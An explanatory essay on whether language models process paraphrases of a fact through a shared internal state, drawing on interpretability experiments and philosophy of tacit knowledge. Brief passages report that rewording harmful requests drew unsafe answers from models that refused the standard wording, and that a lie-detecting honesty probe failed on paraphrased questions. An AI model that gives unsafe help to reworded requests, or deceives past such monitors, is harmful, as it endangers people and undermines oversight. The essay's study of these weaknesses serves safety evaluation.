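# Telling semantic similarity in training data apart from internal representation in language models

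## What does it mean for a model to handle two phrasings in the same way?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and a good one usually gives the same answer to a question however someone words it. For example, it completes both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to" with "Paris". Any reader of English can see, without examining the model, that the two inputs are similar in meaning. It is a separate question whether something inside the model corresponds to that shared meaning and causes the answer in both cases. Philosophers argued over a version of this question, about speakers and early neural networks, before large language models existed. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, now try to answer it by experiment.

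Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains the question with a toy network that can output only "Paris" or "Berlin". Its inputs are prompts about tourist attractions, such as "The Brandenburg Gate is located in" or "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". Budding assumes that training has succeeded and that the network always names the right city. The prompts then fall into groups according to the fact they depend on, with the Eiffel Tower prompts in one group and the Brandenburg Gate prompts in another. This grouping of input-output pairs by meaning is a semantic pattern, and each wording within a group is a phrasing of the fact.

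Suppose two networks correctly complete three phrasings of the Eiffel Tower fact. In the shared network, all three prompts produce the same internal state, which leads to "Paris". In the memorising network, each prompt sets off a separate chain of events, and nothing links the three chains except that they happen to end in the same word. Budding equates this second arrangement with what engineers call overfitting. Nobody could tell the two networks apart by their answers to these prompts, since both get them all right.

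A shared state is evidence that a network links different phrasings of one fact only if prompts about other facts don't produce it. Even a network that memorises everything gives the same output, "Paris", for prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Sacré Coeur, so that shared output doesn't show such a link. The shared network also has a state that the Eiffel Tower prompts produce and the Sacré Coeur prompts do not.

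### The parts of a language model

Real language models are far larger than the toy, and most of them are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the transformer as the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its embedding layer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called the input embedding. Each position in the text then has a running vector, called the residual stream, which passes up through a stack of layers.

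Each layer contains two kinds of component, and both read the running vector and add something to it. Attention heads move information between positions. At any given position, a head computes how much weight to give to each position up to that point, and brings in a mixture of what it finds there in those proportions. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately and transforms what is already there. If h stands for the running vectors and ℓ for the number of the layer, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

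h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The heads and MLP layers only add to the vector, so after any layer it equals the input embedding plus their contributions so far. This lets researchers isolate one contribution and replace it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", "Tower" is the third word. Attention heads have to move whatever the model computes there about the tower to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. In "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to", "Tower" is the fifth word and has different words around it. The model's activations will therefore not be numerically identical for the two prompts, so if it uses the same process for both, the process is the same in a looser sense.

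A model's weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers that a component computes while it processes a particular input. Every phrasing goes through the same layers with the same weights, so in a trivial sense any model handles all phrasings alike, including the memorising network. The more important question is which weights and activations affect the answer for each phrasing.

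Training does not settle whether a model handles two phrasings in the same way. It consists mostly of next-token prediction, in which the model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) stress that this objective reveals little about how a model meets it. A model could in principle tally sequences of words, as older systems did, and learn how often "dog" rather than "cat" follows "The best pet is a". It could also form one internal state for an object described in hundreds of ways, since recognising the object helps it predict the text that follows. Beckmann and Queloz think that current models do both, with crude and sophisticated mechanisms side by side in a single network. If they are right,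 a finding about how a model handles one fact may not hold for another fact in the same model.

### Interventions

An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation or a weight, made to see which outputs change. In activation patching, the experimenter replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run. With the toy network, the experimenter could record the internal state on a Brandenburg Gate prompt, then run the network on an Eiffel Tower prompt, overwrite the state with the recorded one partway through, and let the rest of the computation proceed as normal. If the output switches from "Paris" to "Berlin", the state matters for that prompt. Budding explains that doing the same with the other two phrasings distinguishes the shared network from the memorising one. All three answers switch in the shared network, but in the memorising network, overwriting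 the state that serves the first phrasing changes only that phrasing's answer, because the other two never depended on that state.

In a real model the output is a set of probabilities, and the effect comes in degrees. Barez and colleagues define it as a difference between two runs:

effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

M is any single number that measures the model's performance, such as its score for "Paris" minus its score for "Berlin". If that difference is 5 in the normal run and −3 in the patched one, the effect is 8. Some researchers use zero or the component's average activation as the replacement, rather than an activation from another prompt. A patch lasts for only one run, but a change to a weight stays in place for every later input, so an experimenter can change the weight using one phrasing and then test the others.

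### Three claims and three grades of knowledge

Three claims about the toy network are easy to confuse. The first is that the data contain a semantic pattern. This claim is about prompts and cities, and it would be true even if nobody had built the network. The second is that the network's outputs conform to the pattern, meaning that it answers "Paris" to all the Eiffel Tower prompts. One can check this by running the network and reading its answers. The third is that something inside the network represents the fact, which neither the prompts nor the answers are enough to establish. Much of the confusion arises because the sentence "the model knows where the Eiffel Tower is" can express either the second or the third claim.

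"Representation" here means an internal state that carries information about something and that the model uses as information about that thing when producing its outputs. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a well-known example from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. Anthropic's researchers found a feature, roughly a direction in the space of possible activations, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in several languages and in pictures. Its strongest activations occurred only when the bridge was present. Beckmann and Queloz accept that this correlation might not convince a sceptic, because any system that compresses text well will contain states that vary with the things the text is about. So they also require the feature to play a causal role in the model's behaviour concerning the bridge. Anthropic's researchers had tested for this by forcing the feature to ten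 times its normal maximum, after which the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

The experiment shows that the feature can drive what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary use. A feature that takes over the output when set to ten times its maximum may contribute little when the model answers a plain question about the bridge, and it may contribute for some phrasings of the question but not others. Testing this would require intervening on the feature within its normal range, separately for each phrasing.

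The philosopher Martin Davies, writing in 1990 about the neural networks of the time, distinguished three grades of knowledge of a rule, and Budding applies them to language models. The weakest is conformity, which means that the system's outputs match the rule, whatever produces them. Budding gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It may conform equally well to the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, and to a rule about slitted and round pupils, so its correct answers are not evidence for one rule over the other.

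The strongest grade is explicit knowledge, where the system contains a statement of the rule and consults it. Expert systems such as Cyc, which works from a hand-built store of facts and rules, are the standard example. Such a program answers "Paris" because it looks up an entry recording Paris as the capital of France, and a programmer with access to the store can find and read the entry.

Tacit knowledge lies between the two. No part of the system contains a statement of the rule, but the system's internal causal structure mirrors the structure of the rule. Davies set exact conditions for this, but the toy case illustrates the basic idea. The rule treats all Eiffel Tower prompts as one case, and the shared network also handles them as one case causally, because a single internal state underlies every answer. The shared network is therefore a candidate for tacit knowledge of where the tower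 is, while the memorising network only conforms to the rule. Finding such a structure takes experiments and interpretation, because the rule can't be read directly from the system.

Some philosophers object to calling this knowledge. A person who knows that Paris is the capital of France has the concept of a capital and can use the belief for many purposes, while a causal structure in a network may involve neither. Budding acknowledges the dispute and sets it aside, which seems reasonable, since the shared and the memorising network differ whether or not we call the structure knowledge.

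### What depends on the answer

Suppose a developer corrects a model's wrong answer using one wording of a question and checks that the correction worked. If the answers to other wordings depend on the state or weights that the developer changed, they should change too. Otherwise, the model still gives the wrong answer to anyone who asks differently.

*EngramEdit* (2026) tested factual edits in a model with a built-in memory that it looks up by n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive words. The paper reports making 2,000 edits to this memory and then trying 4,000 paraphrases that had not been used in editing. About 98% of the paraphrases shared at least one n-gram with the updates for their fact, and the edits succeeded on roughly 97 to 99% of these. The remaining 1.95%, some 78 paraphrases, accounted for just over half of all the failures. The edits' success therefore depended largely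 on shared wording, but an overall success rate would hide this because most paraphrases of a sentence reuse some of its words. Ordinary transformers have no such memory, so these figures don't apply to them, but shared wording can still be mistaken for shared meaning wherever the test paraphrases resemble the original.

Probes raise the same problem. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. A company might want one as a lie detector. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an "honesty direction" in models trained on wrong answers. On the original questions, the direction separated honest from dishonest cases with a score of at least 0.9997, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. On paraphrased questions, the score fell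 to between 0.52 and 0.59. The drop was about the same whether the paraphrase swapped a few words or restructured the sentence. Someone who tested the probe only on the original wording would not have known that it barely worked on paraphrases.

Some probes do better. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) trained a probe for a signal about the model's instructions on four wordings and tested it on a fifth, rotating through all five. At layers 24 and 32, the probe carried over to the wording it had not seen. In the earlier layers it did not, and for one wording it scored 0.404 and 0.501, no better than guessing. The early probes seem to have picked up on a verbal cue that this wording lacked. Whether a model handles two phrasings in the same way can therefore depend on the layer.

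Wording may matter most in safety testing, because testers commonly give a model each harmful request in one standard wording and record whether it refuses. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, found that for 5 to 13% of such requests, models from the GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 generation gave a safe response to the standard wording but an unsafe one to at least one of four reworded or translated versions. They also repeated the standard wording five times with two of the models and found no new failures, so chance does not explain the difference. Wording also affects the models that grade the responses. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), rephrasing the grader's instructions changed the measured rate of harmful responses by 10.8 percentage points on average.

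If a model's refusals all depended on one internal state that responded to what the request was for, testing one wording would give good evidence about the others. Zhou and colleagues found requests that a model refused in some wordings but not in others, so whatever produced those refusals did not cover every wording. The requests that a model refused in all five versions are harder to interpret, because five separate habits of refusal would have produced the same result.

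## Why can correct answers to every phrasing not settle the matter?

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) raises a problem about grammar that also applies to language models. He imagines two systems of English grammar, one modelled on Latin and the other a streamlined modern one, that accept exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the Latin-style system and boys at another learn it from the modern one, until nobody can tell them apart by their speech. Both systems fit what every boy says, meaning that they describe it truly, but only one of them guides any given boy, because guiding is a matter of cause and effect.

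The boys in this story are easy to test because they can state the rules they learned. Native speakers of English mostly can't. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that unconscious rules still guide them, so that when two systems of rules accept the same sentences, one can be right about the speakers and the other wrong. Quine challenged this view by asking what evidence could favour one system over the other. The speakers' verdicts on sentences can't, because both systems predict the same verdicts. Quine allowed that other dispositions might, such as a readiness to accept some transformations of a sentence and reject others. Johnson and Lepore, in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*, note that the challenge could be asking either how there could be evidence or whether there is in fact any. Imagining speakers who write out their grammar under hypnosis answers only the first question.

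Asking speakers which rules they use doesn't help because, as Quine objects, we would be asking them the very question for which we lack a test. A language model's account of how it arrived at "Paris" is likewise another output that both the shared and the memorising network could produce.

### A language with a hundred sentences

In 1981 Gareth Evans tried to say what the missing evidence would be, using a language small enough to write out in full. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, works through the example to criticise it. The language has ten names and ten predicates, and every sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. Translated into English, they include "John is bald", "John is happy" and "Harry is bald".

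A theory of meaning for this language is a set of axioms from which one can derive the meaning of every sentence. The 100-axiom theory has one axiom per sentence. The 21-axiom theory has ten axioms for whom the names stand for, ten for what the predicates apply to, and one for how to combine them. Under this last axiom, a sentence is true if its predicate applies to whatever its name stands for. The 20-axiom theory drops the separate axiom for combining and includes the rule in each predicate's axiom instead. Under its axiom for "is bald", joining this predicate to any name makes a sentence that is true if the thing named is bald.

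All three theories give the same meanings for the same 100 sentences, so a speaker who understands every sentence conforms to all of them. Evans proposed that the theories differ in what they imply about the causes of that understanding. A speaker who tacitly knows the 100-axiom theory has 100 separate states, each responsible for understanding one sentence. A speaker who tacitly knows the theory with axioms for words has 20 states, one for each word. Understanding any sentence involves two of these states, and each state is involved in understanding ten sentences.

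We can apply the example to phrasings by replacing the names with ten landmarks and the predicates with ten wordings, such as "___ is in" and "To see ___, travel to", which gives 100 prompts. A memorising network would store 100 answers, while a shared network would have one state for each landmark that works with any of the wordings. The shared network's ten prompts about the Eiffel Tower therefore have a causal common factor, meaning one internal state that helps produce all ten answers, which the memorising network lacks.

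Wright noticed that Evans speaks of 20 states even though the theory under discussion has 21 axioms. The axiom for combining gets no state, because anyone with the right dispositions for names and predicates already combines them correctly. Wright regards this as a defect, since the theory needs that axiom but, on Evans's account, the axiom describes nothing in the speaker. Wright's other complaint matters more for language models. One could keep the 100-axiom list and add a hypothesis with no semantics in it, for example that a single brain state helps to cause the understanding of every sentence containing "John". This would describe the causal structure just as well as axioms about what words mean. A researcher who finds that one state helps to cause all ten Eiffel Tower answers therefore needs a further argument to show that the state is about the Eiffel Tower.

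### The same output from different insides

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) took the argument to its extreme by imagining a machine that holds typed conversations. Its programmers have stored every possible conversation of, say, an hour in which one party's contributions are all sensible. Each time a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. It answers every phrasing of every question sensibly because the programmers put in an answer for each. Block thought the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, and concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

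Nobody could build Block's machine, but the same problem arises in real networks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies small networks that each draw one picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website whose visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues then trained other networks by gradient descent, the standard method, to draw almost exactly the same pictures.

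Kumar and colleagues looked at what individual units in the networks computed and how the picture changed when they altered a single weight. In the evolved network that draws a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth while the rest of the face stayed intact. Changes to the trained network distorted the skull in ways that didn't line up with its individual features. They call the trained network's organisation fractured, because it computes in several unconnected places what the evolved network computes once, and entangled, because it mixes things that the evolved network keeps separate.

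Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured as well, but tiny networks that draw one picture each are weak evidence for that. The pictures do show that two real networks can produce nearly identical images and still respond quite differently when their weights are changed. The researchers could tell which parts of the skull depended on shared machinery only by changing weights, not by looking at the finished picture.

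### What more behaviour can rule out

Some internal arrangements are impossible in practice, such as storing a separate answer for every prompt. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but even with only ten sensible choices at each position there would be 10²⁰ prompts, or a hundred million for every weight in a model with a trillion weights. So a model that copes with arbitrary new prompts must use some of the same machinery for different prompts. Philosophers have long made a similar argument about people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes the argument from novel sentences, which holds that speakers understand countless sentences they have never met, and that the best explanation is that they work out the meanings from the words.

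The argument from size is weak evidence about any particular fact, though. A table of 10,000 facts in 100 wordings each has a million entries, which would fit easily into a model with billions of weights. A model could reuse machinery for most of what it does and still memorise answers to the prompts an experimenter is likely to try.

If a model succeeds with phrasings it didn't meet in training, it isn't just storing answers to exact prompts, but it could still be memorising in other ways. For example, a network could have two separate lists of landmarks and cities, one that it uses for descriptive sentences and one for travel advice. It could handle any number of new wordings of either type, and get both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to" right. Yet no single state would produce both answers, and someone could change the first list without affecting the second.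 Held-out phrasings may also share words with familiar ones, as most of the paraphrases did in the *EngramEdit* tests, so a network could succeed by recognising a few words. And because current models have such large training sets, it is hard to be sure that a wording is new unless the researchers control the training themselves.

Evans looked instead at how people gain and lose abilities. If speakers who have learned "John is bald" and "Harry is happy" then understand "John is happy" without instruction, this favours a theory with axioms for words over the list. It also favours that theory if a person who forgets one sentence containing "John", perhaps through illness, tends to lose the other nine as well. Johnson and Lepore mention that Evans also proposed a third kind of evidence, how speakers perceive the structure of a sentence.

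Seeing which right answers are gained or lost together is much better evidence than the right answers alone, and it is easier to study in networks than in people. Researchers can save copies of a model during training and check whether it learns to answer the ten Eiffel Tower wordings together or one at a time. They can also deliberately damage the model. If it loses all ten answers but keeps its answers about other landmarks, a common cause is the natural explanation.

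It is still not the only one, as a counterexample that Davies published in 1987 shows. *Interpreting Images*, a book chapter on how people understand pictures, explains it in detail. In the example, a person's brain has 100 compartments, each storing the meaning of one sentence. By coincidence, the compartments form a grid, with all the "John" sentences in one row and all the "is happy" sentences in one column. Nutrients reach the compartments through the rows and columns. If the supply to the "John" row fails, the person loses all ten sentences about John, and the same happens to the ten sentences about being happy if the supply to their column fails.

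From outside, this looks just like someone who has lost an axiom for a word. The grid can also imitate acquisition. Suppose the person understands "Harry is sad", which opens the "Harry" row, and "John is happy", which opens the "is happy" column. The nutrients then also reach "Harry is happy", so the person understands it at once. But by any ordinary standard the person knows only a list. The states that the ten "John" sentences share concern plumbing and carry no information about John.

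Davies responded by asking what happens when a speaker revises a meaning. Suppose the speaker comes to think that "John is bald" is about Harry. If a single state fixes whom "John" stands for, and the correction changes that state, the speaker's understanding of the other nine "John" sentences will change too. In the grid, the correction changes one compartment and leaves the other nine unchanged. Davies therefore required that the states that explain how someone understands a group of sentences also explain why revising the meaning of one leads to corresponding revisions in the others. This requirement is one source of the condition Davies calls causal systematicity.

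*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a philosopher's blog post, reports that Davies also used revision to separate the 20-axiom theory from the 21-axiom one. One possible case is that speakers begin to use the combination of a name and a predicate to deny something instead of asserting it. A speaker with the 21-axiom theory could change the separate axiom for combining and so change all 100 sentences at once. A speaker with the 20-axiom theory would have to change the axioms for all ten predicates. The two theories predict the same judgements before the change and after both speakers have adjusted, but they differ about how the adjustment would go.

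The blog post reasonably doubts that revision is safe from a counterexample of its own. Suppose the grid had a clerk who, whenever one compartment in a row changed, rewrote the other nine to match. Revisions would then spread exactly as they would from a single state. Arguably, the clerk must have the information about which sentences go together and what they mean, so the person and clerk together have something like a shared rule. But that argument relies on a description of the clerk, and someone who saw only the person's answers wouldn't know there was a clerk.

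A related example suggests that this kind of evidence shows what a system's answers depend on, but not how the system stores what it knows. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, imagines a person who predicts how other people's hearts will behave by unconsciously experimenting on a spare heart. If the spare heart's muscle became stiffer, one class of predictions would change together and others would stay the same, just as if the person had altered one axiom in a theory of hearts, even though no such axiom is written anywhere. Heal concludes that the person has a tacit theory of the heart on Davies's account, because having one depends on the pattern of causes, not on the form in which the information is stored.

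Wright accepts that evidence about acquisition and loss would be highly significant, but thinks Evans is wrong to treat the brain as the final authority. In Wright's view, we would choose between theories of the brain on the basis of this behavioural evidence. That may well be true of people, whose brains we can't take apart and rerun. But an experimenter can intervene directly on a neural network's internal states, and so can gather internal evidence without first having the behavioural evidence.

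### When the answers disagree

If a model answers one phrasing correctly and another incorrectly, it is tempting to conclude that nothing inside it connects them. This inference fails too. Suppose that a single internal state adds 5 points to the score for "Paris" whenever a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", the rest of the wording adds 2 points to "France", and the model answers "Paris". In "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to", the wording adds 6 points to "France", and the model answers "France". The same state takes part in both cases, but in the second something else outweighs it. (Both answers are true, as it happens, which shows that a difference in output needn't even be an error.)

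Researchers usually measure consistency by counting agreements. The best-known early test is ParaRel, which Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. It contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as the one between a person and their place of birth. For each fact, the researchers put the subject into every pattern for the relation, recorded the model's top answer and compared the answers in pairs:

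consistency = pairs of phrasings with the same answer ÷ all pairs of phrasings

BERT-large, a leading model of a few years earlier, gave matching answers for about 61% of pairs of phrasings. Four phrasings make six pairs, so a model that gives the same answer to three phrasings and a different answer to the fourth matches on only three pairs, or 50%, even though a single internal state might well lie behind the three matching answers. But a model that answered "Paris" to everything would score 100%, so Elazar and colleagues also counted how often a model answered every phrasing of a fact correctly. BERT-large did so for roughly 30% of facts.

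Later models are more consistent on simple facts, and some of their reported inconsistency came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact? Rethinking Prompt Sensitivity in Evaluating LLMs*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. Much of the variation between templates came from rigid scoring, which marked correct answers wrong if they were worded unexpectedly. When another language model judged the answers by their meaning, the variation fell substantially. But better scoring doesn't remove all of the inconsistency. Zhou and colleagues (2026) obtained unsafe answers by rewording requests, and these were differences in what the models did, although the grader's wording can also affect such measurements.

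In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) gave seven models sentences from medical abstracts and asked whether each stated a direct causal relation, a conditional one, a correlation or no relationship. They used GPT-4o-mini to write five paraphrases of every sentence. Accuracy ranged from 17.5 to 32.8%, where guessing would give 25%. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to the four options across paraphrases of the same sentence. For all but one model, the average correlation was below 0.2, where 1 means the probabilities rise and fall together and 0 means they are unrelated. They concluded that the models treat equivalent sentences as unrelated inputs and lack robust causal understanding.

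The correlations are poor evidence for this, because most of the models gave the four options nearly equal probabilities. For the Pythia and GPT-J models, entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was between 1.32 and 1.35 out of a possible 1.39. Suppose that a model gives the options 26, 25, 25 and 24% for one wording, and 24, 25, 25 and 26% for another. The probabilities have hardly changed, yet the correlation is −1, the lowest possible. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues also used KL divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and would be about 0.002 in this example. By that measure the models without instruction tuning were fairly stable, at below 0.15.

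The exception was Qwen, which also had the highest accuracy. Its correlations were above 0.7, so it did not treat the paraphrases as unrelated, but its divergence was above 0.5. Qwen usually put more than 95% of its probability on one option, and a model that confident produces a large divergence whenever it switches options. Qwen was therefore more consistent than the Pythia and GPT-J models by correlation but less consistent by divergence. Only the Dolly models, which are Pythia models with instruction tuning, did badly on both measures. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues also report that, for 60 to 75% of questions, depending on the model, the same wrong answer mostly recurred across paraphrases. They attribute this to ambiguity in the questions. Whatever the cause, this pattern is hard to reconcile with the claim that the models treated the paraphrases as unrelated.

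The task also separates conditional causal statements from direct ones by hedging, such as the word "may". A paraphrase that drops or adds a hedge therefore has a different correct answer, and a model that detected the change would be right to change its label. GPT-4o-mini had instructions to preserve the causal relationship, but a slight change of emphasis could still matter. A model might also detect that a sentence describes a cause but be unable to match this to one of four labels, particularly if it hasn't been trained to follow instructions. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of the study's limitations that they can't tell whether the models never learned the causal patterns or learned them and failed to apply them. They suggest examining the models' internal representations to find out.

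### Is stable behaviour enough for belief?

Some philosophers would say this asks too much. According to dispositionalism, to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in the ways typical of someone who believes it. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) defends a version that includes dispositions to have certain conscious experiences as well as dispositions to behave and reason. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) defends interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Neither view requires a separate internal state for each belief.

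There is a good case for attributing beliefs on the basis of behavior, such as correct answers to every phrasing. People attributed beliefs to one another successfully for thousands of years while knowing nothing about brains. If neuroscientists discovered that your answers to spoken and written questions about Paris came from two separate stores, hardly anyone would conclude that you had never believed that Paris was in France. Similarly, we call someone who enjoys parties, talks to strangers and dislikes being alone an extravert without checking whether one brain state underlies all three. Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978) has an example closer to language models. A programmer says of a rival's chess program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. This is a useful and accurate description of how the program plays, though no part of the program contains that instruction.

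David Chalmers (2025) applies this approach to language models in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He suggests that a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, which leaves open whether it has beliefs in the full sense. By this standard, a model that reliably says where the Eiffel Tower is, however one phrases the question, plausibly has at least a quasi-belief about the tower's location.

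Correct answers to many phrasings may not be enough, even for a dispositionalist. Evans compared a person who believes that some food is poisonous with a rat that has learned to avoid it. As Wright recounts the argument, the person can use the belief in any number of ways, such as protecting the family, harming an enemy or building up immunity with small doses. The rat can only avoid the food, so calling its disposition a belief adds nothing. A model that completes ten sentences with "Paris" and does nothing else with the information is more like the rat. The case would be stronger if the model also used the tower's location to plan a journey or work out the local time there, and noticed when a story put the tower in Rome, as current models often do.

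Block's machine is the hard case for these views because it has all the right dispositions to converse. A dispositionalist can accept that it has beliefs, or can reply that a machine that couldn't exist is no guide to what we should say about machines that do. The second reply is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the network with two lists of landmarks, which could easily exist. On a dispositional view, that network may well believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, just as the network with one list does.

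Dispositionalism and interpretationism are accounts of when it is right to say that a model believes something. They don't explain what produces its answers, and their defenders would say they were never meant to. So a developer can't use them to predict whether correcting the answer to one phrasing will also correct the others.

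## What would count as a shared internal process?

To predict whether correcting one phrasing will correct the others, a developer needs to know what the phrasings would have to share inside the model. In *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990), Davies answered this with three conditions for tacit knowledge of a rule: semantic description, causal systematicity and syntactic structure. Davies thought most neural networks would not meet them. Budding restates the conditions for language models and argues that, with one adjustment, language models can meet them.

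### Davies's three conditions

Semantic description is the easiest condition to meet. The system's inputs and outputs must stand for something, so that it makes sense to group them by meaning. Budding thinks language models qualify because their inputs and outputs are words, which have conventional meanings. The memorising network also qualifies, because this condition concerns only inputs and outputs.

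The main condition is causal systematicity, which concerns what happens inside the model. A process is causally systematic relative to a pattern of input-output pairs, such as all the Eiffel Tower prompts with the answer "Paris", if those pairs have a causal common factor.

On this view, the causes of the answers should mirror their derivations. Suppose we have one axiom for each landmark and one for each wording, as in Evans's theory with axioms for words. Deriving "Paris" for our two Eiffel Tower prompts takes two different wording axioms but the same Eiffel Tower axiom. A model has tacit knowledge of this theory only if the causes of its answers overlap in the same way, with one state that corresponds to the Eiffel Tower axiom and helps cause both answers.

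The remaining condition is syntactic structure. Davies uses "syntactic" for a physical property of an input state that determines what the state causes, not for anything grammatical. A key's shape is syntactic in this sense because a lock responds to it and not to the label on the key ring. A network likewise responds to numbers, whatever those numbers mean. For a single mechanism to handle every Eiffel Tower prompt, the input states for those prompts must share a physical property that engages the mechanism and that the input states for Brandenburg Gate prompts lack. The simplest case would be an input unit that is active whenever a prompt is about the tower.

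None of the conditions requires the common factor to have a meaning that anyone could state. Budding allows for causal structures that guide a model's behaviour but nobody could describe in semantic terms, and calls this tacit knowledge in the metaphysical sense. More often, knowledge may be tacit only in the epistemic sense, which means that researchers could describe the rule but need special tools to find it. A model could therefore meet Davies's conditions without representing the fact.

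### Two scores

These conditions suggest an experiment. Let f be a fact, P(f) a set of its phrasings, and U a set of prompts that don't depend on f. Let Z be an internal variable that might be the common factor, such as a group of activations or weights. The researcher writes down how the answers should change if Z is the common factor, then changes Z and computes two scores:

generality = phrasings in P(f) whose output changes as predicted ÷ all phrasings in P(f)

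specificity = prompts in U whose output stays the same ÷ all prompts in U

Budding expects a fully systematic network to reach 100% on both. A changed answer counts only if it matches the prediction, because almost any damage to a model changes its answers. If the prediction was "Berlin", a switch from "Paris" to gibberish doesn't count.

Suppose a researcher has 10 phrasings of the Eiffel Tower fact and 20 other prompts, four about other sights in Paris and 16 about landmarks elsewhere. None of the 20 has "Berlin" as its answer. The researcher changes Z's effect so that it makes "Berlin" a more likely answer, and keeps the change in place for all 30 prompts.

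| What the researcher changes (invented figures) | Phrasings that switch to "Berlin" | Other prompts unchanged | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state common to all Eiffel Tower prompts | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 100% |
| One stored answer in a memorising network | 1 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 10% | 100% |
| The final layer, through which everything passes | 10 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 100% | 0% |
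| A state common to all prompts about sights in Paris | 10 of 10 | 16 of 20 | 100% | 80% |

Generality is trivial to achieve on its own. The final layer helps produce all ten Eiffel Tower answers, but it also helps produce every other answer. If generality were enough, any network would have a common factor for any group of prompts, even a mix of questions about the Eiffel Tower and cheese. High specificity is just as easy to achieve on its own. A weight that does nothing scores 100%, because changing it doesn't change any answers.

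High scores on both can still mislead if the researcher may choose anything as Z. Suppose Z consists of all ten stored answers in the memorising network, and the researcher changes them together. The answers to all ten phrasings switch, the answers to the other prompts stay the same, and the memorising network gets two perfect scores. The researcher can guard against this by changing parts of Z separately. Each part of this Z controls only one phrasing, whereas changing a tenth of a truly shared state should weaken "Paris" somewhat for all the phrasings, or at least not for only one.

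The type of change also matters. Suppose a model has one slot for whichever landmark the prompt is about, and the slot holds one pattern for the Eiffel Tower and another for the Colosseum. Overwriting the slot with the Brandenburg Gate pattern on every run would change the answer to every landmark prompt to "Berlin". Specificity would be terrible, even though the model handles the phrasings of each fact exactly as Davies had in mind. The researcher should overwrite the slot only when it holds the Eiffel Tower pattern, or change only what that pattern leads to.

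Ten phrasings is a small sample. If a change works for only 74% of all phrasings, it will still work for all ten in a random sample about one time in twenty.

*What do language models know when they know language?*, Budding's 2025 doctoral thesis, bases criteria for such experiments on the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation. Roughly, Woodward holds that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The intervention has to be surgical, meaning that it may affect Y only through X. Activation patching can come close to this ideal. But suppose that Z is meant to be a state about the landmark, and the replacement vector also contains the finished answer "Berlin". The output will switch whether or not the model uses the landmark state, because the change has reached the output by another route.

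### How wide is the pattern?

The state for sights in Paris scored only 80% on specificity because it also changed the answers about four other sights, such as the Louvre. If the researcher had asked about a wider pattern, "sights that are in Paris", those four prompts would have counted as phrasings of it. The same state in the same experiment would then have scored 14 out of 14 and 16 out of 16.

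Davies's definition allows for this, because it makes a process systematic only relative to a pattern. But researchers have to choose the pattern before the experiment. Otherwise, they could define it to fit whichever prompts happened to change. They also need to choose the comparison prompts carefully, because the Louvre prompts are a much harder test than prompts about chemistry would be. Adding 80 chemistry prompts, none of which changes, would raise the specificity of the Paris state from 80% to 96% without revealing anything more about how the model handles the tower.

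Another way a state can be too broad is by holding several facts about the same thing. If one state holds everything the model has stored about the Eiffel Tower, replacing it with the state for the Brandenburg Gate will make the model output that the tower is in Berlin and that it was completed in 1791 instead of 1889. The changed date suggests that the state is a common factor for facts about the tower in general, rather than for its location specifically.

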